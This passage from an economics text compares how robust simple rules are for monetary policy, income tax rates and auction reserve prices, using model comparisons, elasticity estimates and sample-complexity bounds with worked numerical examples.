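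Levin and colleagues' simple rules start from the previous interest rate and raise or lower it in response to inflation and output. In each model, these rules did about as well as rules that respond to more variables, and a simple rule chosen for one model came close to the best achievable in the other three. More complicated rules can overfit a model's assumptions, much as a statistical model can overfit a small sample. Levin and colleagues explain that designers can fine-tune such rules to the dynamics of one model, but that the rules then typically do poorly in the others.

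The result may partly depend on the choice of models. Thomas Sargent suspected that the four models were too similar, and Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson found that the same kind of rule usually destabilises a model in which people only look backwards. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, therefore compared three models that differ much more. In the forward-looking model, inflation and output depend on what people expect, not on their own past values. In Rudebusch and Svensson's backward-looking model, they depend only on the past, so expected future policy has no effect. The third model combines the two.

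The bank's loss is the variance of inflation, plus λ times the variance of the output gap, plus φ times the variance of changes in the interest rate. The table shows how far each rule's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss in each model when λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. For comparison, the actual loss in the US in the 1970s was about 125% higher than in the 1990s. The three-parameter rules respond to the previous interest rate, inflation over the past year and the output gap. "Unstable" means that fluctuations grow without limit.

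| Rule | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all rules for the forward-looking model | 0% | 84% | Unstable |
| Best three-parameter rule for the same model | 4% | 48% | Unstable |
| Best of all rules for the mixed model | 144% | 0% | 68% |
| Best three-parameter rule for the same model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Best of all rules for the backward-looking model | 49% | 32% | 0% |
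| Best three-parameter rule for the same model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Three-parameter rule with the lowest average loss | 26% | 15% | 12% |

Limiting the bank to three parameters makes its rule perform only slightly worse in the model for which it chose them, but doesn't reliably prevent poor performance in the others. Of the two rules chosen for the mixed model, the simple one does far worse than the complicated one in the backward-looking model. The compromise rule in the last row has the same three parameters and performs acceptably in all three models, because Levin and Williams chose its values based on all three.

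When they gave the compromise rule three more parameters and tuned it across the models, its losses hardly changed, at 25%, 16% and 11%. Removing the previous interest rate, which Taylor's original rule also leaves out, did more damage. The losses were then 51%, 34% and 4%, and the average loss rose by about a tenth.

The previous rate matters because spending in the forward-looking model depends on the whole path of interest rates that people expect. If they know the bank will keep rates high for a long time, a small rise has a large effect. The best three-parameter rule for that model multiplies the previous rate, measured from its normal level, by about 1.5. If the rate were 2 points above normal while inflation and output were back to normal, the rule would raise it to 3 points above, then 4.5, and so on. People foresee this and change their spending early, so rates never have to go that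 far. In the backward-looking model nobody reacts in advance, so the bank has to carry out the increases, and the economy swings more and more widely. Although the rule has only three parameters, it relies entirely on the assumption that people anticipate future rates.

Levin and Williams then ran the compromise rule in five models that they had not used to choose it. Its loss exceeded the lowest achievable by 5% in one model, 29% in another and about 50% in the other three. They call such results reasonable "although not stellar", which seems right. Taylor and John Williams, in their 2011 survey *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy*, also conclude that well-designed simple rules are more robust than policies optimised for a single model. The qualification "well-designed" matters, because some of the three-parameter rules in the table perform badly.

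### Where no simple rule works

If the bank cares only about steady inflation and steady interest rates (λ = 0), even the compromise rule does badly. Its losses exceed the lowest achievable by 127%, 61% and 38% in the three models, and by 56–190% in the five further models. No single strength of response to the output gap suits all three models. In the backward-looking model, the bank can influence inflation only by changing output, so it has to respond strongly. In the other two, it influences inflation largely through expectations, and a strong response to output makes inflation less steady.

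Levin and Williams describe this in terms of "fault tolerance", a phrase from engineering. A model is tolerant if the loss rises slowly as the rule's parameters move away from their best values. When the bank also cares about output, all three models are fairly tolerant, so a compromise rule adds little to the loss. For instance, if the bank responds too strongly to inflation, output becomes less steady, but steadier inflation makes up for part of the loss. A bank that gives no weight to output has no such offset when it errs in one direction.

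These tests assume that the bank observes the output gap without error, so they leave out another weakness that the Taylor rule shares. Economists have found that estimates of normal output are poor, especially at the time of the decision. Anyone can check the rule's arithmetic, but not the estimate of the gap it uses. Under Taylor's coefficients, a two-point error in that estimate shifts the interest rate by a full point.

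### Rules that respond to forecasts

The bank may do better by responding to forecasts, because interest rates affect inflation with a delay and a forecast can take in much more information than today's inflation rate. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tested forecast-based rules in five models, again all with rational expectations. The best rules never used forecasts more than a year ahead, and they reduced the bank's loss by at most about 20% compared with rules based on current inflation and output.

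Rules that look further ahead can make inflation depend on arbitrary beliefs. Suppose the bank responds only to the inflation it expects in three years. If people suddenly expect higher inflation next year but expect it to fade by the third year, the bank does little. Borrowing becomes cheaper after allowing for inflation, so spending rises and inflation increases as people expected. Economists say such a rule allows multiple equilibria.

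Levin and colleagues checked ten rules from earlier research, several of them by central bank staff. Eight allowed multiple equilibria in at least one of the five models. One rule, which has only two coefficients and responds to the inflation forecast for 15 quarters ahead, allowed them in all five.

Some economists had hoped to simplify these rules further by dropping the output gap, because they argued that an inflation forecast already reflects it. For a central bank that gives output a third of the weight of inflation, dropping it raised the loss by 734% in a small forward-looking model and 167% in a model built at the Federal Reserve. The increase was only 2% in a third model with a lot of momentum, so a designer who had tested the simpler rule in that model alone would have thought it safe.

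Levin and colleagues propose a benchmark rule:

change in interest rate = 0.4 × (inflation forecast for one year ahead − target) + 0.4 × output gap

When output has a third of the weight of inflation, or the same weight, this rule's loss stays within 20% of that of the best rule based on current data in all five models. But the five exclude the backward-looking model, in which the rule is most likely to perform badly. The rule carries the previous interest rate forward in full, which tends to destabilise that model.

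A forecast also depends on a model. When the bank used the wrong model both to choose its rule and to make its forecasts, its losses usually grew, though they stayed within 50% of those under the best rule based on current data. Outsiders also find an inflation forecast harder to check than last year's inflation.

A rule can also be robust to errors in a model's parameters but not to errors in its structure. In *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005) find that a rule that only stabilises wage inflation performs nearly as well as the best possible policy, and that it still performs well when they vary the model's parameters. But the best policy depends heavily on how the model represents wage contracts.

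### Uncertainty that calls for caution, and uncertainty that does not

Central bankers often respond to doubts about their models by moving interest rates less. William Brainard gave the classic argument for this in 1967. Suppose the bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points. Each 1-point increase in the interest rate lowers inflation by 1 point on average, but the true effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the bank raises the rate by 2 points, it hits the target on average, but the expected squared miss is 0.5² × 2², or 1. If it raises the rate by 1.6 points, it falls short by 0.4 on average, and the expected squared miss is 0.4² + 0.5² × 1.6², or 0.8.

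In general, if the average effect is a and its standard deviation is s, the bank should make a fraction a²/(a² + s²) of the move it would make if it knew the effect for certain. It should move less because a larger move makes the result less predictable. This applies only to uncertainty about the policy's effect. If the bank is unsure what else will affect inflation, but those disturbances are unrelated to the strength of the policy's effect, it should act as it would without the uncertainty. Brainard also recognised that when the two are related, a stronger response may be better.

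Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead consider a central bank that has one model but suspects that shocks may behave worse than it predicts. The bank imagines an opponent who picks the shocks to hurt it and incurs a penalty for departing from the model. The penalty keeps the opponent from choosing implausibly severe shocks, and a low penalty represents a bank with little trust in its model.

A one-period example shows why this can call for a stronger response. Inflation will be 3 points too high unless the bank acts, and each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by 1 point. The loss is the squared excess of inflation plus the squared change in the rate. A bank that trusts its model raises the rate by 1.5 points, for a loss of 4.5. If an opponent can add w points to inflation at a penalty of 2w², the bank's best response is to raise the rate by 2 points. The opponent then adds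 1 point, and the bank's loss is 8. With the same shock, raising the rate by only 1.5 points would have given a loss of 8.5. If no shock comes, the stronger response gives a loss of 5 instead of 4.5.

Unlike the bank in Brainard's case, which doubts the effect of its own policy, this bank knows that effect. An extra point of inflation hurts more when inflation is already high, so the bank brings inflation down further in advance. According to the abstract of Onatski and Williams's *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, different assumptions about uncertainty may lead to drastically different "robust" policies. A bank therefore cannot decide which direction to move based only on a wish to be careful.

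Designing a rule for the worst case near one model can also make it more fragile in other models. Marc Giannoni found that, in the forward-looking model with uncertain parameters, the robust rule depends even more heavily on the previous interest rate than the ordinary best rule. Levin and Williams point out that such rules are unstable in the backward-looking model. Sargent had recognized that the method is limited because the opponent can change the shocks, but the shocks still spread through the economy as the bank's own model predicts.

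The bank could instead include all three models in its uncertainty set and minimise the largest loss. When λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, this is what it gets:

| | Loss in forward-looking model | Loss in mixed model | Loss in backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable in each model | 9.6 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| Three-parameter rule with the lowest average loss | 12.1 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| Three-parameter rule with the lowest worst-case loss | 12.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

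Compared with the compromise rule, the worst-case rule lowers the loss by 1 in the mixed model but raises it by almost 9 in the backward-looking one. It is still the better rule by the worst-case standard, which counts the whole loss, including the large part in the mixed model that the bank can't avoid. The compromise rule is much better by the regret standard, with a largest regret of 3 compared with about 10 for the worst-case rule. The two rules have the same form and are equally easy to inspect.

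### Rules found by reinforcement learning

Some researchers now search for rules with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and gradually favours those that score well. Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer applied this method to US interest rates in *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They estimated how inflation and output had responded to interest rates between 1987 and 2007, then trained linear rules and neural networks on the estimated economy. They found that the trained rules beat both common rules, such as Taylor's, and the Federal Reserve's actual decisions.

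They acknowledge that the comparison assumes the estimated responses would have stayed the same under the new rules, which is the assumption Lucas attacked. A neural network can respond differently to high and low inflation, which helps if the economy behaves that way, but this flexibility doesn't make the assumption any more likely to hold.

The inflation example shows how little the choice between a linear rule and a neural network can matter. If the simulation fixes expected inflation at zero, the best either can learn is to set inflation to k/2. If simulated people instead expect whatever inflation was last period, and the program minimises its average loss over a long run, the best inflation rate is zero. The program can surprise people in one period, but surprises average out to zero as long as inflation stays within bounds. The average loss is then k² plus the average squared surprise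 plus average squared inflation, and no rule can do better than keeping both at zero. What the program learns therefore depends on how the simulated people respond. The AI Economist, which designs taxes in simulation, claims to escape the Lucas critique by letting the simulated taxpayers learn too.

Letting simulated people adapt helps only if real people adapt in a similar way, and the three models of Levin and Williams show how much the results can depend on this. A neural network also makes it harder to meet Lucas's condition that the public and economists understand the policy in the same way. A household or bond trader can work out by hand what the bank would do under a linear rule if inflation reached 6%, but would have to run the program if the rule were a neural network. An economist predicting their behaviour would then first have to guess what they thought the network would do.

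## An income tax rate computed from an estimated elasticity

The simplest income tax takes the same share of everyone's income and pays everyone an equal grant. The government chooses only the tax rate, which determines how large a grant it can afford. Anyone can read the rule and check their tax bill. Economists have a one-line formula for the best rate, which depends on the elasticity of taxable income. This elasticity is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%.

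### The formula

Call the tax rate t and the elasticity e. Suppose the government raises t by a small amount d. If nobody reacts, it collects an extra d on every pound of income. But the share that people keep, 1 − t, falls by a proportion d/(1 − t), so income falls by a proportion e × d/(1 − t), and the government loses t on each pound that disappears. Revenue is highest when the gain and the loss are equal:

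1 = e × t/(1 − t), so t = 1/(1 + e)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives a rate of 80%, and an elasticity of 1 gives 50%.

This version ignores what taxpayers lose. Let g be the social cost of taking a pound from taxpayers in proportion to their incomes, compared with the benefit of paying out a pound in equal grants. Each extra pound of tax is then worth only 1 − g, and the best rate is

t = (1 − g)/(1 − g + e)

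Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl (2020) derive an equivalent formula in *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness*. Suppose half the population earns £20,000 and the other half £60,000, and the government values an extra pound at 1.5 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The second group earns three quarters of all income, so g, the average of these two values weighted by income, is 0.75. The best rate is then 50% if the elasticity is 0.25, and 20% if it is 1.

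The formula assumes that people choose their income well, so that a small change in it neither helps nor harms them. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) considers people who let AI agents carry out these decisions. If an agent takes on more work than is good for its user, a tax rise that reduces the work helps her directly, so the government needs to know more than the elasticity to set the rate.

### What an error costs

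Suppose income is proportional to (1 − t)^e, so the elasticity is the same at every tax rate. If the true elasticity is 1, revenue is proportional to t(1 − t). A government that believes the elasticity is 0.25 charges 80% and gets 0.16, while a rate of 50% would have given 0.25. It therefore loses 36% of the revenue it could have had. The table compares this with other errors:

| Believed elasticity | Chosen rate | True elasticity | Best rate | Revenue lost |
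|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.75 | 57% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.25 | 80% | 5% |

Moderate errors lose little revenue because revenue changes little near its peak. The large error does more harm when it understates how much people respond than when it overstates it, and the difference grows once taxpayers' gains and losses are included. In the first row, both the treasury and taxpayers lose. Leaving aside the grant, taxpayers' gain from working is 84% lower than at the best rate. In the second row, taxpayers gain about £2 for every £1 that the treasury loses.

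A single rate does protect the government from some other errors. Lockwood and colleagues also compute schedules with a different marginal rate at each income. If they treat the elasticity as certain, the best schedule is jagged just below $50,000 and $100,000, because a lower marginal rate where many people earn similar amounts avoids discouraging them all. But the reform itself will change what they earn, and the government cannot predict by how much. A single rate can't overfit the income distribution, so the government's main risk is that its estimate of the elasticity is wrong.

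### Why the elasticity changes

People can reduce their taxable income by claiming deductions as well as by working less. Using the same US tax records, Kumar and Liang (2016) estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 for taxable income but only 0.2 for a broader measure of income. The formula gives a rate of 59% for the first elasticity and 83% for the second.

A government can lower the elasticity by allowing fewer deductions or by making income harder to hide. In *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income*, Slemrod and Kopczuk (2000) treat the elasticity as partly the government's choice. Kleven (2022) likewise says that avoidance and evasion reflect policy choices and that governments should minimise both. A low tax rate may be the best rate for a badly designed tax base, but improving the base could be better than accepting the low rate.

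Some of the income that disappears from personal tax returns may also reappear elsewhere. If the elasticity is 1 but half of the missing income is reported as company profit taxed at 25%, the revenue-maximising rate is 56% instead of 50%. Looking back on this research, Kopczuk still considers its treatment of such shifting inadequate.

Estimates from small tax reforms can understate how strongly people would respond to a large one. Suppose a worker with an elasticity of 0.5 earns £40,000 and pays 30% in tax. If the rate rises to 35%, adjusting her income would make her only about £36 a year better off, counting both the pay she gives up and the effort she saves, so she may not bother. If the rate rises to 60%, adjusting would make her about £1,400 a year better off. A researcher who studied only the small reform might estimate an elasticity near zero, and the formula would then give a rate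 near 100%.

In *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions*, Chetty (2012) uses this reasoning to reinterpret earlier studies of labour supply. In the studies of how much people work, workers who ignored the tax changes would typically have lost less than 1% of their earnings. After allowing for frictions that keep workers from responding to tax changes, Chetty estimates an elasticity of 0.33 for how much people work and 0.25 for whether they work at all.

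The elasticity also depends on how long people have to respond, because changing careers or getting more education takes years. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2012) surveyed the evidence and report that most research covers responses within one year or up to five. They believe there are "no convincing estimates" of the long-run elasticity, which is the one a tax designer needs most.

Even a correct estimate of the elasticity at today's tax rate can mislead, because the elasticity may change with the rate. Suppose that higher rates make it worthwhile to hire tax advisers, so the elasticity is proportional to the tax rate, and that it is 0.25 at the current rate of 30%. The formula gives a rate of 80%, but the elasticity there would be 0.67. Revenue is highest at a rate of 65%, and a rate of 80% raises about an eighth less.

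If this government re-estimated the elasticity after each reform, it would move the tax rate from 80% to 60%, then to 67%, and eventually settle at 65%, which is the best rate. Re-estimation led the central bank, by contrast, to pointless inflation. But the government would reach the best rate only if each new estimate captured the full long-run response, and taxpayers would have to live with some very large reforms in the meantime.

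Kleven (2020), in *Sufficient Statistics Revisited*, notes that such formulas assume, among other things, that policy changes are small. More general formulas require many more estimates, and Kleven concludes that any version governments could apply in practice relies on a fuller model of the economy. The formula's rates also need further adjustment in the simulations of *LLM Economist* (2025), which uses language models as taxpayers, because the elasticity in each tax bracket depends on how the whole population behaves.

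### The range of estimates

Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, analysed 1,720 estimates from 61 studies. The estimates vary with the setting and the statistical method, and researchers tend to report their results selectively. According to a summary on Austaxpolicy, the selective reporting is more pronounced in published articles than in working papers, and for income after deductions than for income before deductions.

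Lockwood and colleagues describe how far other economists disagree. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez doubt that taxes change real earnings much, Seth Giertz studied responses over three to six years, and Charles Jones built a model in which taxes also discourage new ideas. The table shows the rate that each elasticity would imply for a government that wants only revenue:

| Source | Elasticity | Revenue-maximising rate |
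|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Liang, broad income | 0.2 | 83% |
| Chetty, how much people work | 0.33 | 75% |
| Diamond and Saez, upper limit | 0.57 | 64% |
| Kumar and Liang, taxable income | 0.7 | 59% |
| Giertz | 0.78–1.46 | 41–56% |
| Jones, highest value | 2.36 | 30% |

These figures don't all measure the same response, and Lockwood and colleagues inferred the last one from Jones's recommended tax rates. But a government could defend putting almost any of them into the formula.

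Lockwood and colleagues also asked nine prominent public finance economists about the elasticity over at least 30 years. On average, they expected it to be 0.57. They gave only a one-third chance to the range from 0.3 to 0.5, which contains the preferred estimates of several recent surveys, and a 12% chance to values above 1. Nine people are a very small sample, but their uncertainty seems reasonable given the lack of long-run evidence.

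### Choosing the estimate to get the rate

A government can support a high tax rate by citing elasticity estimates based on broad income or short periods, or a low rate by citing estimates based on taxable income and longer periods. It doesn't have to falsify any data or change the formula in either case.

The choice of elasticity is contentious in the debate over top tax rates. When a tax applies only to income above a threshold, and people above it earn three times the threshold on average, the revenue-maximising rate is 1/(1 + 1.5e), where e is the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.25 gives 73%, while 0.57 gives 54%. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours lower taxes, complains that economists who advocate top rates of 73–83% relied on "selective (and arguably low)" estimates, though critics could accuse Cato of preferring high ones.

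An automated designer can make the same kind of choice without favouring any particular rate. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5, the current tax rate is 30%, and a program has ten independent, unbiased estimates of the elasticity, each with a standard error of 0.15. The program picks the combination of estimate and tax rate with the highest predicted revenue. The predicted revenue from any tax rate increase is higher when the estimated elasticity is lower, so the program picks the lowest estimate, which averages about 0.27.

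With an estimated elasticity of 0.27, the program recommends a tax rate of 79%, although the best rate is 67%. It predicts that revenue will rise from 30 to 57 per 100 of current income, but revenue rises only to 43. The best rate would have raised 46. As with the optimiser's curse, the error in predicted revenue (14) is much larger than the revenue lost by choosing the wrong rate (3). Limiting the program to a single tax rate doesn't prevent this error, because the program selects among estimates rather than among complicated taxes.

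The formula does make the choice easier to detect. If a government says it wants only revenue and charges 80%, anyone can work out that it assumes an elasticity of 0.25. A critic can then ask which data it used and why. But if the government also gives weight to taxpayers' losses, it has to publish either that weight or the elasticity before critics can work out the other. A rate of 50% could come from an elasticity of 1 and no weight on taxpayers' losses, or from an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75.

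Critics who identify the elasticity the government assumed still need better evidence to correct it. The government could commit to a sample, an income measure and a time horizon before calculating any tax rates, so that it couldn't choose among estimates afterwards. This commitment would not remove an error that all the estimates share, such as missing the long-run response.

### Building doubt into the rate

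Lockwood and colleagues argue that governments should take uncertainty into account when they choose a policy, instead of choosing one from a best estimate and checking later how sensitive it is to that estimate. In one of their examples, the elasticity is 0.1 with 70% probability and 1.1 with 30% probability, so the best estimate is 0.4.

Suppose a government that wants only revenue has these beliefs and currently charges 30%. The table shows revenue per 100 of current income under four ways of choosing a rate:

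| How the government chooses | Rate | Revenue if e = 0.1 | Revenue if e = 1.1 | Average revenue | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with the best estimate | 71% | 65 | 27 | 54 | 9 |
| Highest average revenue | 84% | 72 | 17 | 56 | 18 |
| Highest worst-case revenue | 48% | 46 | 35 | 43 | 28 |
| Smallest largest regret | 72% | 66 | 26 | 54 | 8 |

The highest average revenue comes from a very high rate. If people respond strongly, most of their income disappears at such rates, so raising the rate further loses little revenue, and the average depends mostly on the case in which they respond weakly. At 84%, the government would raise only 17 if the elasticity were 1.1, compared with 30 now. A government that wants protection from that outcome would choose 48%. All four rules are simple, since each is a single number, but only the worst-case rule guarantees more revenue than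 the current tax.

Lockwood and colleagues call a policy robust if it maximises average welfare, so their method corresponds to the second row. Their adjustments are smaller than those in this revenue example because they also count what taxpayers lose. With two types of earner and a single tax rate, the best-estimate rate is 42.9%. The robust rate is 47.2% if the grant is fixed in advance, and 45.2% if the grant has to shrink when revenue falls short.

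They then let the rate vary with income and use the probabilities from their survey. If the budget has to balance only on average, the robust schedule raises marginal rates on incomes above $100,000 by about 7 percentage points, and the expected welfare gain is worth 0.7% of consumption, or $138 billion a year. If the budget must balance whatever the elasticity turns out to be, the schedule raises those rates by about 5 points, and the expected gain is worth 0.2% of consumption, or $37 billion a year.

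The second estimate seems more relevant to a country with nobody to insure it against disappointing revenue. In that case, the robust schedule is worse than the best-estimate schedule when the elasticity is very high, and it does the most harm at 1.5. The direction of the adjustment also depends on where the government starts. Lockwood and colleagues note that the best rates in their example are well above the current one, so a strong response means lower incomes. If current taxes were too high, a strong response to reform would instead raise incomes.

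Other kinds of doubt can make the best tax less progressive. In *Robust bounds on optimal tax progressivity* (2024), Bhandari and colleagues consider a government that fears errors in its estimate of how earning ability varies across the population. The government plans for the worst distribution close to its estimate, which makes its best schedule less progressive. They contrast their approach with that of Lockwood and colleagues, who assign probabilities to a few uncertain parameters.

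Vairo (2025), in *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation*, extends Carroll's model of contracts to taxes. The government knows only some of the ways each type of worker could earn income. Suppose it taxes the first £50,000 at 50% and doesn't tax the rest. A worker who earns £50,000 keeps £25,000. If he finds an equally demanding job that pays £100,000 one time in three and otherwise nothing, he still keeps £25,000 on average, but average tax revenue falls from £25,000 to about £8,300. If the government taxed all income at 50%, he would keep only about £16,700 on average in the risky job, so he would turn it down.

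When workers are alike, Vairo finds that the best worst-case tax is a single rate, possibly with a grant. If the government wants only revenue, this is Carroll's linear contract, and the half share corresponds to a 50% tax. When workers differ, marginal rates that rise with income can be optimal, and under some conditions only rising rates are. These rates let the government collect a larger share from more productive workers without observing their ability. How quickly the rates should rise depends on how workers differ and how much the government dislikes inequality.

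Sampling error calls for a different adjustment. Suppose a government wants people to drink one litre less of a sugary drink each week. It estimates that a £1 tax reduces weekly consumption by 0.5 litres, with a standard error of 0.5. The usual formula treats this estimate as exact and gives a tax of £2. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, recommend a cautious version, similar to Brainard's, which gives £1. If the estimate were 0.1 litres with the same standard error, the usual formula would give £10 and the cautious one about 38p.

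With this single target, the usual formula has an infinite expected loss, because estimates near zero lead to enormous taxes. When a government uses one tax to pursue several targets, such as the consumption of different groups, the cautious formula's worst-case expected loss is at most 10.4% above the lowest possible. Only a government that ignores its data and leaves the tax unchanged achieves that minimum, so the small extra risk seems well worth taking.

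An income tax rate cannot grow without limit in the same way, but an elasticity estimate near zero still pushes it towards 100%. Montiel Olea and colleagues also advise governments to prefer a noisy estimate that is right on average to a precise one with a moderate bias. By this standard, a rough estimate of the long-run elasticity may be more useful than a precise estimate of the first-year response.

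Different statistical methods can give very different answers from the same data. Kasy (2017), in *Optimal taxation and insurance using machine learning*, used a health insurance experiment to calculate the share of medical bills that patients should pay. A conventional formula gave 50%, while a method that maximises average welfare over the possible responses gave 18%. Either number is easy to understand, but a reader can't tell from it how much it depends on the method.

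For some reforms, a government doesn't need to estimate an elasticity. Moore (2022) shows that to predict how people's responses to a small change in a tax bracket's threshold will affect revenue, the government needs only the share of taxpayers with incomes right at the threshold, which it can get from existing tax returns. But it still needs an elasticity to decide whether to raise a single tax rate from 30% to 80%, and its tax returns contain no evidence of how people would behave at 80%.

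## Auctions fitted to past bids

Suppose a seller has recorded what 100 past buyers were willing to pay for a good. Ninety-nine valued it at £1 and one at £200. The seller now wants to set a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell to the next buyer. A reserve of £1 would have sold to all 100 buyers and earned an average of £1 per buyer. A reserve of £200 would have sold to only one but earned an average of £2, so £200 is the best price on these records. But if the £200 was a clerk's typing error for £2.00, no buyer will pay that much and the seller will earn nothing.

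The rule has one parameter and is easy to read, but the seller has still overfitted, because a single record decides the price. This can happen even if every record is correct. Suppose one buyer in 1,000 values the good at £200 and the rest value it at £1. A price of £200 earns an average of 20p per buyer, but about one sample in ten of this size contains a £200 buyer and leads the seller to charge that price. This would practically never happen with 10,000 records, but more records don't help if clerks mistype one value in every hundred.

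Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden (2014), in *Making the Most of Your Samples*, analyse a repair they call a guarded reserve. The seller ignores any price that fewer than a chosen share of the recorded buyers would have paid. With a guard of 5%, the seller rules out £200 and charges £1. The rule still has one parameter, so the protection comes from the guard rather than from a simpler rule. If 1% of buyers really do value the good at £200, the guard reduces the seller's average revenue from £2 to £1.

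### How many records a seller needs

Sellers do use past bids in this way. Yahoo, for example, used them to guide the reserve prices in its auctions of search advertising. The number of observations a seller needs to come within a given distance of the best auction, or of the best one in some class, is called the sample complexity. For a seller who chooses among N prices, none above H, a bound takes four steps:

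1. For any one price, the average revenue over m independent records differs from the true average by more than ε with a probability of at most 2exp(−2mε²/H²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
2. The chance that at least one of the N prices is off by more than ε is at most N times as large.
3. That chance is at most δ if m is at least (H²/2ε²) × ln(2N/δ).
4. By the basic inequality, the price with the highest recorded revenue then earns at most 2ε less than the best of the N prices.

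A seller choosing among 10 possible prices of up to £10 needs about 1,200 records for every estimate to be within 50p of the truth with 95% certainty. With 1,000 possible prices in the same range, it needs about 2,100. With 10 prices of up to £200, it needs about 480,000. The number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class and with the square of the highest possible payment. In the opening example, a seller who considers only £1 and £200 has the smallest class that still leaves a choice, but with 100 records the formula gives a margin of error of about £30 on each estimate.

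Without some limit on buyers' values, no number of records is enough. Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, give the example of a buyer who values the good at M² with probability 1/M and at zero otherwise. The best price is M², which earns M on average. If M is 10,000, a seller with 100 records has a 99% chance of seeing only zeros, and would then have to guess the price.

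Researchers therefore assume something about how values are distributed. One common assumption, labeled "thin tails" in the table, is that very high values are no more likely than under an exponential distribution. A weaker one, called regularity, is that each extra buyer the seller reaches by cutting its price adds less revenue than the one before. Huang and colleagues found how the required number of records grows for a seller with one buyer. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019) did the same in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* for auctions with n bidders who may differ from each other. The table applies their rates to a seller who wants at least 99% of the highest possible revenue. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only orders of magnitude.

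| What the seller assumes about values | Records needed with one buyer | Records needed with n bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | 1,000 | 10,000 × n |
| Regular | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 × n |
| Between 1 and H | 10,000 × H | 10,000 × n × H |

Every seller in the middle column chooses a single price, but the number of records differs by a factor of a thousand between the first two rows. So how often extreme values occur matters far more here than the number of parameters.

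When there is one buyer and the distribution of values has thin tails, the seller needs about 10,000 records to estimate accurately what any one price earns, but fewer to find a good price. If the sample happens to contain too many low values, the estimates for neighbouring prices all fall together, so their ranking hardly changes. An error that affects all the rules equally does no harm, as in the basic inequality.

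A seller who has seen only one past value and charges that value earns at least half of the highest possible revenue if the distribution of values is regular. If the distribution has thin tails, charging 85% of that value guarantees 58.9% of the highest possible revenue. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two rules earn 67% and 74% of it, respectively.

### Bidders who differ from each other

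When all bidders' values come from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction with one reserve price maximizes expected revenue. When the distributions differ, the seller has to handicap the stronger bidders. Myerson's optimal auction converts each bid v into a "virtual value", v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability that this bidder's value is below v and f is the density. The bidder with the highest positive virtual value wins and pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

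Suppose Ann's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Bob's between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If Ann bids 0.8 and Bob bids 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so Ann wins with the lower bid and pays 0.7. To run this auction, the seller needs to know both distributions in detail.

*The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions* (Morgenstern and Roughgarden, 2015) proposes a family of auctions between these extremes. In a t-level auction, each bidder has t thresholds, and his level is the number of them that his bid reaches. The good goes to the bidder with the highest level. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) describes a version in which the higher bid breaks ties. With one level, that version is a second-price auction with a separate reserve price for each bidder.

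Give Ann thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, and Bob thresholds of 1 and 1.25. Ann's bid of 0.8 then reaches level 2 and Bob's bid of 1.2 only level 1, so Ann wins and pays 0.75. The average revenue from Ann and Bob under each auction is:

| Auction | Numbers the seller must estimate | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, no reserve | None | 0.417 |
| One level | 2 | 0.625 |
| Two levels | 4 | 0.641 |
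| Optimal | Both distributions | 0.646 |

The first threshold brings in most of the gain, but a single level, meaning one personal reserve price per bidder, does not always come close to the optimal revenue. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen report that, with regular distributions, personal reserve prices guarantee only half of the optimal revenue, and that this guarantee is tight for some pairs of bidders. When values lie between 0 and 1, a number of levels proportional to 1/ε is enough to come within ε of the optimum.

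More levels also make it easier to fit noise. The sample bound for a list of N prices does not apply directly, since thresholds can take any value. Morgenstern and Roughgarden instead set an arbitrary revenue target for each of m past auctions and count the possible patterns of targets met and missed. A t-level auction's pattern depends on where its nt thresholds fall among the recorded bids and the targets, so the number of possible patterns grows only as a power of m. To fit pure noise, the class of t-level auctions would have to produce all 2^m patterns, which it cannot do once m exceeds roughly nt × log(nt). This limit, called the pseudo-dimension, replaces the logarithm of N in the bound.

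Leaving out constants and logarithms, the seller loses about 1/t by using only t levels and about √(nt/m) by estimating the thresholds, so adding levels reduces the first loss but increases the second. For two bidders, the total loss is smallest with 10 levels when the seller has 500 records, and with 100 levels when it has 500,000. These are worst-case figures. A seller facing Ann and Bob would lose only 0.005 by using two levels, so with 500 records it should probably use only two.

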